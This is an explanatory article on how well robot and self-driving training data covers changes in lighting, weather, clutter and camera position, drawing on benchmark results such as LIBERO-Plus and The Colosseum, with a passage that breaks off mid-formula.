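# How well training data for robots and self-driving vehicles covers lighting, weather and clutter

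## What it means for training data to cover the conditions a machine will meet

Robots and self-driving vehicles are embodied agents, which are AI systems that sense and act in the physical world through a body, such as a mechanical arm, a humanoid frame or a car. Engineers once programmed most of their behaviour by hand. Increasingly, they instead use recordings to train a policy, a learned program that turns sensor readings into actions. A policy depends heavily on what its recordings contain. If they all come from one bright laboratory, the robot has no examples of a dim hallway and may not behave sensibly in one.

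Coverage is the extent to which a dataset contains the conditions, and combinations of conditions, that a machine will meet. Conditions differ in factors, which are properties of a scene such as lighting, weather, floor colour, camera position and clutter (the crowd of objects in view). Objects that play no part in the task are called distractors. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in the training data and those the machine meets in use.

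### Learning from demonstrations and labels

Robot arms often learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task, using a device such as a virtual-reality controller or a small replica of the arm, while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's commands many times a second. Each recording is called a demonstration. Training then adjusts the policy until its output for each recorded reading is close to the person's command. The simplest form, which treats imitation as ordinary prediction, is called behaviour cloning.

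Black, Brown and colleagues, in *π0.5*, set out the usual recipe for a vision-language-action model, a policy that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. Write *o* for the observation (camera images and joint positions), *ℓ* for the instruction, *a* for the next short run of actions and *D* for the dataset. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

average over *D* of log π(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*).

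Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the demonstrator's actions. The training objective averages only over the dataset *D*, so a condition absent from *D* adds no term to it. Any skill the robot shows in that condition has to carry over from similar examples.

Much of a self-driving car's training also uses labels. In recorded frames, annotators draw a box around each pedestrian and vehicle, or a mask that assigns individual pixels to an object. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes both forms. A perception model learns to reproduce these labels, and other software plans a route around the objects the model detects. Some developers also train the car to drive by imitating a human driver's steering and braking.

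A modality is a kind of sensor signal. A colour camera records light but not distance. A depth camera also measures the distance to each point in the image. Lidar scans the scene with a laser to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points, while radar uses radio waves to measure range and speed (*Real Deep Research for AI, Robotics and Beyond*, 2025). Other sensors measure the robot itself. Encoders measure the angle of each joint, and a force sensor at the wrist measures the total load but not where the contact is. Touch sensors map pressure across a fingertip, but they detect little until the finger touches something.

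A gap in the data can therefore affect one modality but not another. Switching off a lamp changes every camera image but not the joint angles. Some touch sensors, however, work by filming a soft gel from behind, and *Physical AI* notes that these are sensitive to illumination too.

### Scarce data, and large data without variety

Developers of language models started with books, web pages and code that people had already written. Robot data, by contrast, does not exist until somebody runs a robot or a simulator, as *Teach and Grow* (2026), a proposal for a robot-learning architecture, points out. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that every hour of data collection on a real robot requires hardware, an operator and a reset of the scene. Web images are plentiful and help a model to recognise a cup, but they do not include the motor commands for lifting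 it or the forces on the fingers.

*A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) estimated that Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than two million robot recordings, held about 1/200,000 as many tokens (the small units into which models divide their data) as a large language-model corpus. Pools have grown since. *PrimeSim* (2026), which describes a learned simulator, gathered 30,110 hours of demonstrations from 22 robot platforms, some of them simulated, but that is still less than three and a half years of continuous recording. Developers make up for limited data by adding examples from other sources. Black and colleagues had about 400 hours from mobile robots in real homes, and 97.6% of the examples in their first training phase came from elsewhere, such as different robots and the web.

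Recordings are easier to collect for cars than for robots, because anyone who drives a car fitted with sensors produces them. But labelling them takes work, and a fleet in a dry city will record very little fog however many kilometres it drives.

A dataset's size is the number of recordings it contains, and its diversity is how much those recordings differ. The survey by Ye and colleagues lists QT-Opt, a dataset with 580,000 recordings, or about 800 hours, of a single task, grasping. It also lists DROID, which has 76,000 recordings, or 350 hours, but spans 86 tasks. Ye and colleagues judge that diversity often matters more than size for training policies.

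*Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) shows that a large dataset can still miss a condition the robot may meet. The dataset contained over 115,000 human-collected demonstrations with more than 100 objects, from three locations, but the robot's head camera kept the same orientation throughout. Under familiar conditions, the trained robot picked up the right object in 91.7% of trials. That fell to 45.8% after the researchers turned its head. They ran only a couple of trials per object for each change, so the percentages are imprecise, but a drop of half is hard to attribute to chance. Another 100,000 demonstrations from the same angle would not have improved the dataset's coverage of camera angles.

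Diversity of one kind doesn't guarantee coverage of another. Robot datasets now span hundreds of tasks, but Ye and colleagues find them still concentrated on short, light-contact jobs such as picking things up and putting them down. A factory that wants parts pressed together would find little of this data useful.

### Coverage and representativeness

In a representative dataset, conditions occur about as often as they do where the machine will be used, but people also use the word more loosely. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) points out that "representative data" can mean data that matches a population's proportions, or simply enough data to predict well for every relevant group. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, call the first kind a miniature and the second coverage, which means having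 at least one of everything, in no particular ratio.

A dataset can cover a condition without being representative, and the reverse is also possible. If a town has fog during 20% of its driving hours, a 1,000-hour dataset with 10 hours of fog covers fog, but at a twentieth of the proper share. If an overturned lorry across an unlit road appears in one driving clip out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 clips from that town is representative in the usual sense but has about a 90% chance of containing no such lorry.

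Combinations of conditions are harder to cover than single conditions. A dataset can have the right share of fog and the right share of darkness but no foggy nights. Ten factors with two settings each give 1,024 combinations, and a proportionate sample will contain no examples of many of the rare ones. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite an effort to rebalance the people shown in ImageNet, a large image collection. It could handle only one attribute at a time, because combining attributes such as race and gender made the subgroups too small.

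Representativeness and coverage also require different evidence. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative of a population whose distribution is unknown. Claiming that data is representative therefore requires figures about the place of use, such as how many hours are foggy or how many homes have pale floors. A claim of coverage needs only a list of conditions to check the data against, though the list may have gaps.

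With a fixed budget, there is a trade-off between mirroring the population and covering its rare cases. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measured this trade-off on US census records by training models on samples of about 31,000 Californians to predict income. The sample that mirrored the population gave a mean squared error of 0.7915, almost the same as training on the full set of 156,532. A sample that favoured unusual people gave 0.8321, about 5% worse. But it narrowed the gap between predictions for White residents (62.2% of the data) and Native American residents (0.9%) from 0.24 to 0.16, on a scale where zero means no disparity. A second measure, which took actual incomes into account, also showed a narrower gap. Another sampling method, which picked records unlike one another, raised the error by only about 1% and narrowed the gap less. Income tables are very different from camera images,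 so the sizes of these effects will not transfer. The trade-off itself should, because every recording spent on a rare condition is one fewer for a common one.

### Weighting error by how often each condition occurs

The proportions matter most when somebody boils a test down to one number. Overall error is the sum, over all conditions, of how often a condition occurs times the error under it:

*E* = Σ *p*(*c*) × *e*(*c*)

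Here *p*(*c*) is the share of the time that condition *c* holds, and *e*(*c*) is the error rate while it does. Suppose a car's pedestrian detector makes errors in 2% of cases in clear air and 30% in fog, and the test set contains 1% fog. The reported figure is

0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 30% = 2.28%.

In the town with 20% fog, the same detector gives

0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 30% = 7.6%.

Both numbers are correct for the same detector. The second is more than three times the first because the conditions the detector handles poorly make up a different share of what it meets in the town.

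The weights also affect what engineers work on next. Suppose they have time to halve the error in either clear air or fog, but not both. The clear-air fix lowers the test error from 2.28% to 1.29%, while the fog fix lowers it only to 2.13%, so a team that goes by its test error will work on clear air. In the town, however, the fog fix helps more, leaving 4.6% error compared with 6.8% for the clear-air fix.

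If a test's error is published separately for each condition, anyone can weight those errors by how often each condition occurs on their own streets. This requires enough test cases per condition. If 1% of driving happens in fog, a proportionate test of 1,000 cases has only ten foggy ones, and one extra mistake among them raises the estimated fog error by ten percentage points. It therefore makes sense to test on far more fog than its natural share and apply the true weights afterwards. The weighted average still has limits. It treats fog as a single condition, though fog ranges from haze to near-zero visibility, and it counts a missed pedestrian and a missed traffic cone as equal errors.

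### Three causes of failure

An error rate does not show why a machine failed. In *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) imagine a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been poor, or the motion may have come too late, and only evidence from the separate components can show which. Where light, weather and clutter are involved, three other explanations are easy to confuse.

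The sensor may receive too little signal. A camera needs outside light, so its image of a dark room is mostly noise. Lidar and radar send out their own energy, so they work in the dark, although fog scatters a lidar's light. More training data cannot restore information that the sensor never captured, but a lamp, a different sensor or a lower speed might help.

A policy may also fail when the signal is good, because it never learned the condition. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, turning the robot's head left the pictures sharp, but the policy had no demonstrations from that angle. This is the failure that more varied recordings can fix.

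A policy produces an action for any input, even one unlike its training data, and gives no warning that the input is unfamiliar. If software could flag such inputs, the machine could slow down, stop or call for a person. Ye and colleagues describe ThriftyDAgger, in which a robot requests help when its situation looks novel or the estimated risk of failure is high. Self-driving cars have the same problem with their operational design domain, the stated set of places, weather, light and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. Excluding fog from that domain protects people only if something detects the fog.

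One rough way to separate these problems is to show the sensor recording to a person. If the person can't make out the pedestrian either, more labels will not help much. If the person can see the pedestrian clearly, missing training examples are the more likely explanation. Whether the system gave any warning is a separate question that should be answerable from the logs. The 30% error in fog in the example above could include all three problems, and new fog recordings would remove only the part caused by missing examples.

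### How errors compound

The errors discussed so far are independent of one another, as they are when a model labels photographs. When a machine acts, one error can lead to another. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot's work as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting, in which each action influences the next observation. For example, a car that steers slightly too far left gets a slightly unusual view of the road. If its training demonstrations came from a driver who stayed in the middle of the lane, they contain few views like this and few examples of how to steer back. The car is then more likely to make another error, which takes it further from the middle. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) traces the first observation of this effect to Pomerleau's work in 1989.

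*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst-case bound on how mistakes accumulate when a machine imitates an expert. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step while the machine remains in situations the expert visited, and let *T* be the number of steps. In the worst case, the first mistake puts the machine in an unfamiliar situation and every later step goes wrong too. A first mistake at step 1 then means *T* mistakes in total, one at step 2 means *T* − 1, and so on. Each of these cases has probability at most ε, so the expected total is at most ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2, which is within the paper's bound of *T*²ε. With ε at 0.1% and 100 steps, isolated mistakes would average 0.1 per run, while the worst case averages about 5, or fifty times as many. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 100 steps in ten seconds. Many real mistakes are harmless,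 since a gripper that arrives a millimetre off will usually still close on the cup.

Continuous actions, such as steering angles and joint speeds, add a difficulty because a policy can come close to the expert's value but hardly ever match it exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that for some tasks a simple, smooth policy's error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. More elaborate policies, including those that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this exponential growth. So can plain behaviour cloning, if the demonstrations are sufficiently "spread" around the expert's usual path. This condition is also a coverage requirement, but it applies to the machine's own positions and movements rather than to the weather, as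 in the earlier examples.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger for collecting the missing data. The learned policy runs, and an expert supplies the correct action for each situation it reaches, including those its mistakes lead to. These examples are added to the dataset, and the policy trains again on everything collected so far. After enough rounds, if the expert can recover quickly from the policy's mistakes, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*². The method requires an expert to stay available, and on a real road or in a real kitchen somebody must also keep the early, error-prone versions of the policy from doing damage.

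In later clothes-folding experiments with household robots, Ye and colleagues report that additional expert demonstrations helped less and less, while human corrections recorded where the robot's own policy had failed kept improving it.

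## Robot arms tested under changed lighting, clutter and backgrounds

Researchers learn which gaps in a dataset matter most by training a policy, changing one factor of the scene and counting how often the robot still completes its task. Xie and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2023, which included the head-turning test. Their robot, a seven-jointed arm on a wheeled base, had to pick up one of six named items, such as a drinks can or a bag of crisps, from the top of a cabinet.

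The tests varied five factors. Bright LED lamps with coloured filters tinted the scene and cast new shadows. Patterned paper on the cabinet top changed the table texture, and the same paper on an acrylic wall behind the cabinet changed the background. The tests also added new distractor objects and changed the angle of the robot's head.

The robot's success rate fell from 91.7% to 88.9% with new backgrounds, 83.3% with new lighting and 80.6% with new distractors. It fell much further with new table textures (52.8%) and new camera angles (45.8%). Each variation had only 12 trials, so the lighting figure represents 20 successes in 24 trials and the background figure 32 in 36. A few different outcomes would change the order of the three smaller drops, but would not close the gap between them and the two larger ones.

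The robot's success rate fell by 3 points with the paper on the wall and by 39 with it on the table. One reason may be that the robot had started from a different spot in each demonstration, so the training recordings showed many backgrounds but only three tables. Xie and colleagues also built a simulator, Factor World, in which new backgrounds were harder than new lighting or distractors. They suggest that the real results differed because the real recordings had more varied backgrounds. If so, the finding that backgrounds are easy applies to that dataset and not to robots in general. When the number of training environments in the simulator rose from 5 to 100, the largest loss from any one factor shrank from 40 points to less than 10.

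Two details of the training affect how far the lighting result carries over to other robots. The training images were randomly cropped and shifted in brightness, contrast and hue, so the policy was trained on artificially recoloured scenes. Almost two-thirds of the demonstrations came from other settings and tasks, such as opening a fridge. A policy trained without those demonstrations did about as well on unchanged scenes but clearly worse on changed ones.

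### Twenty simulated tasks and fourteen kinds of change

Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues (2024) found a different ordering in *THE COLOSSEUM*. They applied 14 kinds of change to 20 simulated tasks, from opening a drawer to emptying a dishwasher. Six altered the colour, texture or size of the object the robot handles, such as a wine bottle, or of the object that receives it, such as a rack. Six altered the surroundings: light colour, table colour, table texture, wall texture, distractors and camera position. The last two altered friction and mass. Four of the five models learned from 100 demonstrations per task, none of which included these changes. The fifth used large pretrained models and needed no demonstrations.

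A single change to the scene cut success rates by 30% to 50%. Extra distractor objects, a new colour for the target object and new lighting lowered success rates the most. When all the changes were applied together, success rates fell by at least 75%.

Moving the camera hurt the performance of the two models that work from flat images. It had little effect on the two that first use depth readings to rebuild the scene in three dimensions, because the rebuilt scene looks much the same from either camera position. Xie and colleagues found camera angle to be the hardest factor for their robot, but it used only colour images, so their ranking partly reflects the type of input.

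Pumacay and colleagues also trained one of the models, PerAct, on scenes that combined all the changes. Without this training, PerAct completed 34.5% of unchanged tasks and 6.4% of fully changed ones. The training raised its success rate on fully changed tasks by 21.1 points to 27.5%, still below the original rate on unchanged tasks. Some of the changes evidently make the task itself harder, regardless of the training data.

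These tests were simulated, so the team recreated four of the tasks with a real arm and 3D-printed objects. They trained PerAct separately in simulation and on the real arm, then compared its success rates under each change. The simulated scores accounted for about 61% of the variation in the real ones (R² = 0.614). Agreement was closer for lighting and distractors, with an R² of at least 0.74, and weaker for camera position and table texture, at around 0.5. These figures are rough because the real robot learned from only five demonstrations per task and was tested on two variants of each change. They support using the simulator to guess which lights or distractors will cause trouble, but not to predict success rates.

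### Seven factors and ten vision-language-action models

Many newer policies score above 90% on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such scores hold up under changed conditions. It tested ten published policies while varying seven factors: lighting, background textures, object layout, image noise such as blur or fog, the wording of the instruction, the position of the outside camera and the starting pose of the arm.

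They altered the lighting in four ways:

- **Diffuse colour** is the tint that surfaces reflect evenly in all directions. A pure red setting makes every object reddish.
- **Direction** is the angle of a parallel light source, which changes how objects are shaded.
- **Highlights** are the bright spots on shiny surfaces such as metal. A higher setting makes them stand out more.
- **Shadows** of the arm and the objects are either on or off.

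The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed.

| Model | Unchanged | Light | Background | Layout | Noise | Wording | Camera | Arm pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 31.6 | 19.3 | 26.8 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 81.5 | 59.7 | 37.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 72.3 | 51.4 | 73.2 | 16.8 | 43.7 |
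| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | 97.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 73.2 | 76.3 | 83.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 70.4 | 79.4 | 61.0 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 70.3 | 75.8 | 63.3 | 66.4 | 24.8 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 63.9 | 17.6 | 67.0 | 4.0 | 41.1 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 39.4 | 12.2 | 44.2 | 0.3 | 30.2 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 34.3 | 25.3 | 71.8 | 4.3 | 50.3 |
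| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 80.1 | 58.3 | 36.7 |

Moving the camera and changing the arm's starting pose lowered scores the most, by about 60 points each on average. Changing the lighting lowered them by about 30 points on average, much the same as changing the layout. The drop from lighting ranged from 6 points for one version of OpenVLA-OFT to 72 for the original OpenVLA. In the failures that Fei and colleagues examined, moving the light had cast new shadows, and the robot misjudged where its target was.

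Results also differed between tasks. The finished benchmark has 10,030 altered scenes, including 1,142 with changed light. In the scenes with changed light, π0-FAST completed 95.3% of the tasks in one LIBERO group and 37.0% in another.

Fei and colleagues attribute the good lighting scores largely to the wrist camera, which is close to the object and captures much the same shapes however the room is lit. To test this, they replaced the external camera's picture with a black frame. Three models still completed 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of their tasks. When every camera's picture was black, success fell to nearly zero.

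In the table, OpenVLA-OFT lost 11 points under changed light with a wrist camera and 27 without one. The original OpenVLA, which also has no wrist camera, lost 72. The missing camera therefore accounts for only about 16 points of the 61-point gap between OpenVLA and the version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera. The other 45 must come from differences in the models' design and training.

LIBERO may also make the models look more robust than they are. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene barely affected five of them, but moving the target object greatly reduced their performance, which suggests that they had partly memorised its position. In one test, the robot was told to fetch butter but still fetched the alphabet soup, as it had in training. A policy that reaches for a memorised position does not need a good view of the object, so it could seem robust to poor light without having learned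 much about handling changes in lighting.

To test whether wider coverage would help, Fei and colleagues replayed LIBERO's recorded actions in altered scenes and kept over 20,000 successful runs. Further training on these runs raised OpenVLA-OFT's overall score on the finished benchmark from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but the training angles were only 5° away from the test angles, so this was close to the best case for added data. Success with changed arm poses, which the new recordings did not include, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

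### When two factors change at once

A real kitchen differs from a laboratory in many ways at once. Xie and colleagues found that most pairs of changes were no worse than the harder change alone. The real robot succeeded 52.8% of the time with a new table texture, 55.6% when the background was also new and 50.0% when the texture was combined with new distractors. In Factor World, 16 of 21 pairs gave results within 6% of those for the harder factor alone. They concluded that researchers can study the factors separately.

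*LIBERO-Plus* reports less encouraging results, from 2,000 runs of OpenVLA-OFT per condition. Success was 82.1% with changed light, 57.3% with a moved camera and 39.7% with both. The combined figure would be about 57% if only the harder change mattered, or about 47% (0.821 × 0.573) if the two changes acted independently. It was lower than both, and chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. With changed light and background together, success was 67.1%, against 70.4% expected if the two acted independently. That difference could be chance, but success was still lower than with either change alone.

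The experiments used different policies, tasks and ranges of change, so both findings may be correct for their own setups. A buyer who sees only single-factor scores should assume that combined changes reduce performance at least as much as multiplying those scores would predict. For example, a robot that keeps 80% of its performance under each of three changes would keep at most about 51% under all three.

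### From one object on the table to eight

Many robot demonstrations take place on nearly empty tables, so the training data contains little clutter. In an extreme case, Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, recorded 2,000 demonstrations of a real arm putting groceries into a bin, 250 for each of eight items, never with more than one grocery item on the table. They trained four standard models on these recordings: π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5.

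The instruction named one item, and the researchers placed 0, 1, 4 or 7 other items (distractors) around it, all of them familiar from training. Each model made 100 attempts with each number of distractors. With none, every model succeeded at least 80% of the time. As the researchers added distractors, the standard models' success rates fell below 10%, and π0 succeeded in 5% of attempts with four distractors.

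π0 succeeded less often than the 20% expected from a robot that picks up one of five items at random and never fumbles. Choosing the wrong item therefore cannot be the whole problem, and the researchers also saw collisions and spurious grasps.

In a simpler test, the team put a single item on the table and asked for a different one. The correct response was to do nothing, but π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 picked the item up, often in more than 75% of attempts. In the training demonstrations, the only item on the table had always been the right one, so the models could score well without using the instruction.

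Vo and colleagues fixed much of the problem without recording any cluttered demonstrations. Their software outlines every object in the camera images, and a vision-language model picks out the ones the instruction refers to. The software then hides everything else and gives π0 a depth image of what remains. With this filter, π0 succeeded in 92.7% of attempts with one distractor, 85.0% with four and 79.2% with seven. Hiding the other objects produced most of the gain, since π0 still reached 83% with four distractors when the team used colour images instead of depth.

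The filter still depends on varied training data. The program that outlines objects learned from about 70,000 varied photographs of indoor items, which are easier to obtain than demonstrations, as well as frames from the robot. The filter also fails in some cases. When a mayonnaise bottle partly hid the mustard, the filter treated the two as one object. Even after optimisation, the extra processing lengthened an average run with π0 from 26.5 to 29.8 seconds.

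Models that practise with distractors decline more gradually. In *What to Ignore, What to React*, Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained two models in simulation with distractors on the table, first with demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for each success). With eight distractors, half of them unfamiliar, OpenVLA completed 56% of its attempts and π0.5 completed 21%. These results are only loosely comparable with those of Vo and colleagues, because the task and the models' training differ.

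To separate choosing the right object from handling it, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, recorded both whether the gripper came close to the correct object and whether the robot finished the task. In their simulated tests, INT-ACT, a version of π0 approached the correct object in 99.0% of runs on the basic tasks and 82.9% on tasks with distractors. Its completion rate fell further, from 47.6% to 25.2%. The worst cases combined clutter with tricky wording, such as a request for orange juice with an orange next to the carton.

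The grocery experiment also tested new backgrounds, with a single item on the table. Scattered coloured paper lowered the standard models' scores by roughly 10 to 15 points, and a new tablecloth lowered them by another 5 to 15. With the tablecloth in place, a new backdrop behind the table made no noticeable difference. The surface under the object mattered more than the wall behind it, as with the patterned paper in the experiment by Xie and colleagues.

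### How much lighting matters

*The Colosseum* ranks lighting among the three changes that harm performance most, and performance also fell sharply under changed lighting in two 2026 experiments. Peng and colleagues tested four kinds of unfamiliar scene, and π0.5 did worst under unfamiliar lighting, completing only 28.5% of its attempts.

In *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested a real two-armed robot on switching on a lamp, dispensing soap and folding shorts. All of its demonstrations used standard lighting. With the best of three image encoders (the part of a policy that turns a picture into numbers), the robot succeeded 81% of the time in that light. Its success rate fell to 51% when the team added a bulb that cast shadows, to 43% when they dimmed the lights and to 53% when they added two distractors.

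Fang and colleagues describe recent models as "relatively robust" to lighting and background changes, especially after pretraining on diverse images. They did not test lighting themselves because their simulator pastes objects onto photographs, which makes the light hard to change. They cite a 2023 paper by Xie and colleagues, whose real-world lighting result comes from 24 trials of a policy trained on recoloured images. In that paper's simulated tests, performance still dropped sharply under many of the changes with two encoders pretrained on web pictures and on video of people.

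Later papers provide stronger support. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six newer models on *LIBERO-Plus* and found that the lighting changes had little effect on their performance. *Look Before Acting* (2026) reports success rates of up to 100% for a real robot in unfamiliar light, though on only two tasks, picking up fruit and pouring cola.

Pretraining on robot data is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for handling changed light, so it does not settle the disagreement. OpenVLA was pretrained on over 970,000 robot recordings before its use on LIBERO, and it still scored 4.4% under changed light. The encoder in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues was pretrained on 32,041 hours of first-person video of people. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a small policy, with 56 million parameters trained from scratch and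 no large-scale robot pretraining, that lost just 1.6 points to lighting on *LIBERO-Plus*. The most similar design attaches a small action network to a frozen vision-language model, so pretraining on images may still help.

The camera setup explains part of the difference. In *LIBERO-Plus*, a wrist camera reduced OpenVLA-OFT's loss by about 16 points. But the robot that dispensed soap and folded shorts had two wrist cameras and still lost 30 to 38 points.

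Results depend on the severity and type of the change. Any ranking of the factors reflects how far the experimenters pushed each one, because no common unit converts a dimmer lamp into centimetres of camera movement. *The Colosseum* drew the brightness of each lamp's red, green and blue light from a range between zero and half of the maximum, which includes no light at all. *M-WAM* (2026) multiplied the brightness of the camera images by 0.3, which darkens the picture but leaves every shadow in place. The models' scores fell by 6 to 12 points.

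Performance falls much further when the lighting is designed to disrupt the robot. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) optimised a spotlight for this purpose and reduced standard models to near-zero success. This shows how severe the effect of lighting can be, but not how often an ordinary lamp would have the same effect.

Results also depend heavily on the benchmark and the training that goes with it, most clearly for OpenVLA. It completed 4.4% of tasks under changed light on LIBERO and 72.1% in the simulator that Peng and colleagues used. The second version was trained on about 16,000 demonstrations of its task and then practised with varied tables and distractors. The gap shows that OpenVLA has no fixed tolerance for changed light. But the two tests also used different lights, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of harsher lighting changes.

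Peng and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that training matters. They added a training objective that penalises the policy if its actions change when software edits an image to remove distractors and swap the background. A second objective rewards it for acting differently when the target moves. Success under unfamiliar lighting rose from 28.5% to 51.7% for π0.5 and from 72.1% to 80.5% for OpenVLA, although the original and edited images never differed in lighting. The policies seem to have learned more generally which parts of an image to ignore.

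The best 2026 models lose little on standard simulated tests when the lighting changes moderately. Camera position remains a bigger problem in those tests. The six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* averaged 58.3% with moved cameras, up from about 26% for the ten models that Fei and colleagues tested a year earlier. In the November test, raising the cameras by 5 cm lowered the comparison models' scores by 39 to 57 points. The model introduced in *M-WAM* lost under 7 points, but it uses depth, and the researchers recalculated its camera calibration after the move. There is less evidence about lighting on real robots, and it is more mixed. Adding one bulb or dimming the room lowered some scores by 30 points or more, which is a reason not to rely on the simulated scores alone.

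The effect of changed lighting also depends on the task. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) reports real-robot tests under blue, red, pink, green and warm white light. Every method did notably worse on two tasks that required the robot to find particular blocks, whose appearance changed a great deal under the coloured lamps. Randomly recolouring training images, the common remedy, can make such tasks harder. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* reports that this made models more robust to lighting but taught them to disregard colour, so they were worse at telling objects apart by colour. A variant that kept each object's hue avoided most of that loss.

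## Large pooled robot datasets and the misleading patterns they contain

Few laboratories have the resources to record demonstrations across many rooms, lighting conditions and camera positions. Google's RT-1 dataset of roughly 130,000 demonstrations took 13 robots and 17 months to collect, according to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works. Yet it covers only two scenes, by the count in *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024). Researchers therefore pool recordings from many laboratories. The pooled data is more varied than any single laboratory's, but each laboratory records its own tasks in its own rooms, so a model can infer the task from the look of the room.

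### Open X-Embodiment and DROID

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into one format. At its release the pool held over a million recordings from 22 types of robot, including single arms, two-armed robots and four-legged ones. Some of the datasets have one colour camera, while others have several, or depth cameras as well. The Franka, a common research arm, appears in the most scenes, but the xArm and the Google Robot supply the most recordings. Most tasks involve picking things up and putting them down, usually on a laboratory table.

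O'Neill and colleagues trained on this mixture by taking one camera view from each dataset and reducing every action to seven numbers for the gripper's movement, rotation and opening. They did not align the robots' coordinate systems, so the same seven numbers can produce very different motions on different robots. A policy therefore benefits from identifying which dataset an image came from, which also lets it guess the task without using the instruction.

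DROID, by contrast, was one project with a shared plan. Over 12 months, 50 people at 13 institutions recorded 76,000 successful demonstrations on 18 identical robot setups. Each had a Franka arm on a wheeled desk, two stereo cameras on adjustable tripods and a third at the wrist. The stereo cameras also provide depth. The 564 scenes come from 52 buildings, including offices and homes as well as laboratories, though all are in North America, Asia or Europe.

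Khazatsky and colleagues count a scene as new only if the robot's surroundings change substantially, so a new tablecloth does not qualify. By that count, Open X-Embodiment had 1.4 million recordings from 311 scenes, or about 4,500 per scene, compared with about 135 in DROID. DROID's collectors usually moved to another scene after 20 minutes. Before then, their software prompted them to change the lighting, move a camera, nudge the robot's base, or add and remove objects.

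### How a policy learns the wrong cue

Suppose two laboratories pool their recordings, all of which show both a cup and a drawer. The brightly lit laboratory contributes 1,000 demonstrations of lifting the cup, and the dim one contributes 1,000 demonstrations of opening the drawer. Every recording comes with the correct written instruction.

A policy trained on this pool could use the instruction to choose its task, or it could ignore the instruction, lifting the cup whenever the image is bright and opening the drawer whenever it is dim. Both rules fit all 2,000 recordings, so the training objective does not favor using the instruction. A policy that learned the brightness rule would open the drawer when asked to lift the cup in the dim room. Researchers call this shortcut learning, where a policy relies on a feature that has nothing to do with the task but happened to predict the right action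 in training.

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) gives a limit on how much an instruction can help during training. Write *a* for the action, *ℓ* for the instruction and *v* for the image. Then

*I*(*a*; *ℓ* | *v*) ≤ *H*(*ℓ* | *v*).

The left side measures how much the instruction improves the policy's prediction of the action once it has the image. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is given the image. In the two-laboratory pool, the image fully determines the instruction, so the right side is zero and the instruction does not improve the policy's predictions.

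*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a policy would ignore the instruction because neural networks learn simple patterns first and favour features that differ a lot between datasets. Rooms look very different from one another, while instructions such as "pick up the cup" and "pick up the can" are much alike.

Recording ten times as many demonstrations in the same way would not help, because the pool would have 10,000 bright cup-lifts and 10,000 dim drawer-openings, and brightness would still predict the task every time. If each laboratory instead kept to 1,000 demonstrations but recorded half with the lamps on and half with them off, the bright images would show 500 cup-lifts and 500 drawer-openings, and so would the dim ones. Brightness would then predict the task only half the time, and training would push the policy away from relying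 on it.

Varying the light removes one shortcut, but the policy could still tell the rooms apart by the colour of the walls or the height of the camera. If both laboratories record both tasks equally often, the policy can't use any difference between the rooms to identify the task.

Xing and colleagues express this with a score for how closely a task-related factor and an irrelevant one go together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other). For two equally large datasets with no tasks and no irrelevant conditions in common, the score is

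4 / (*C* + 4),

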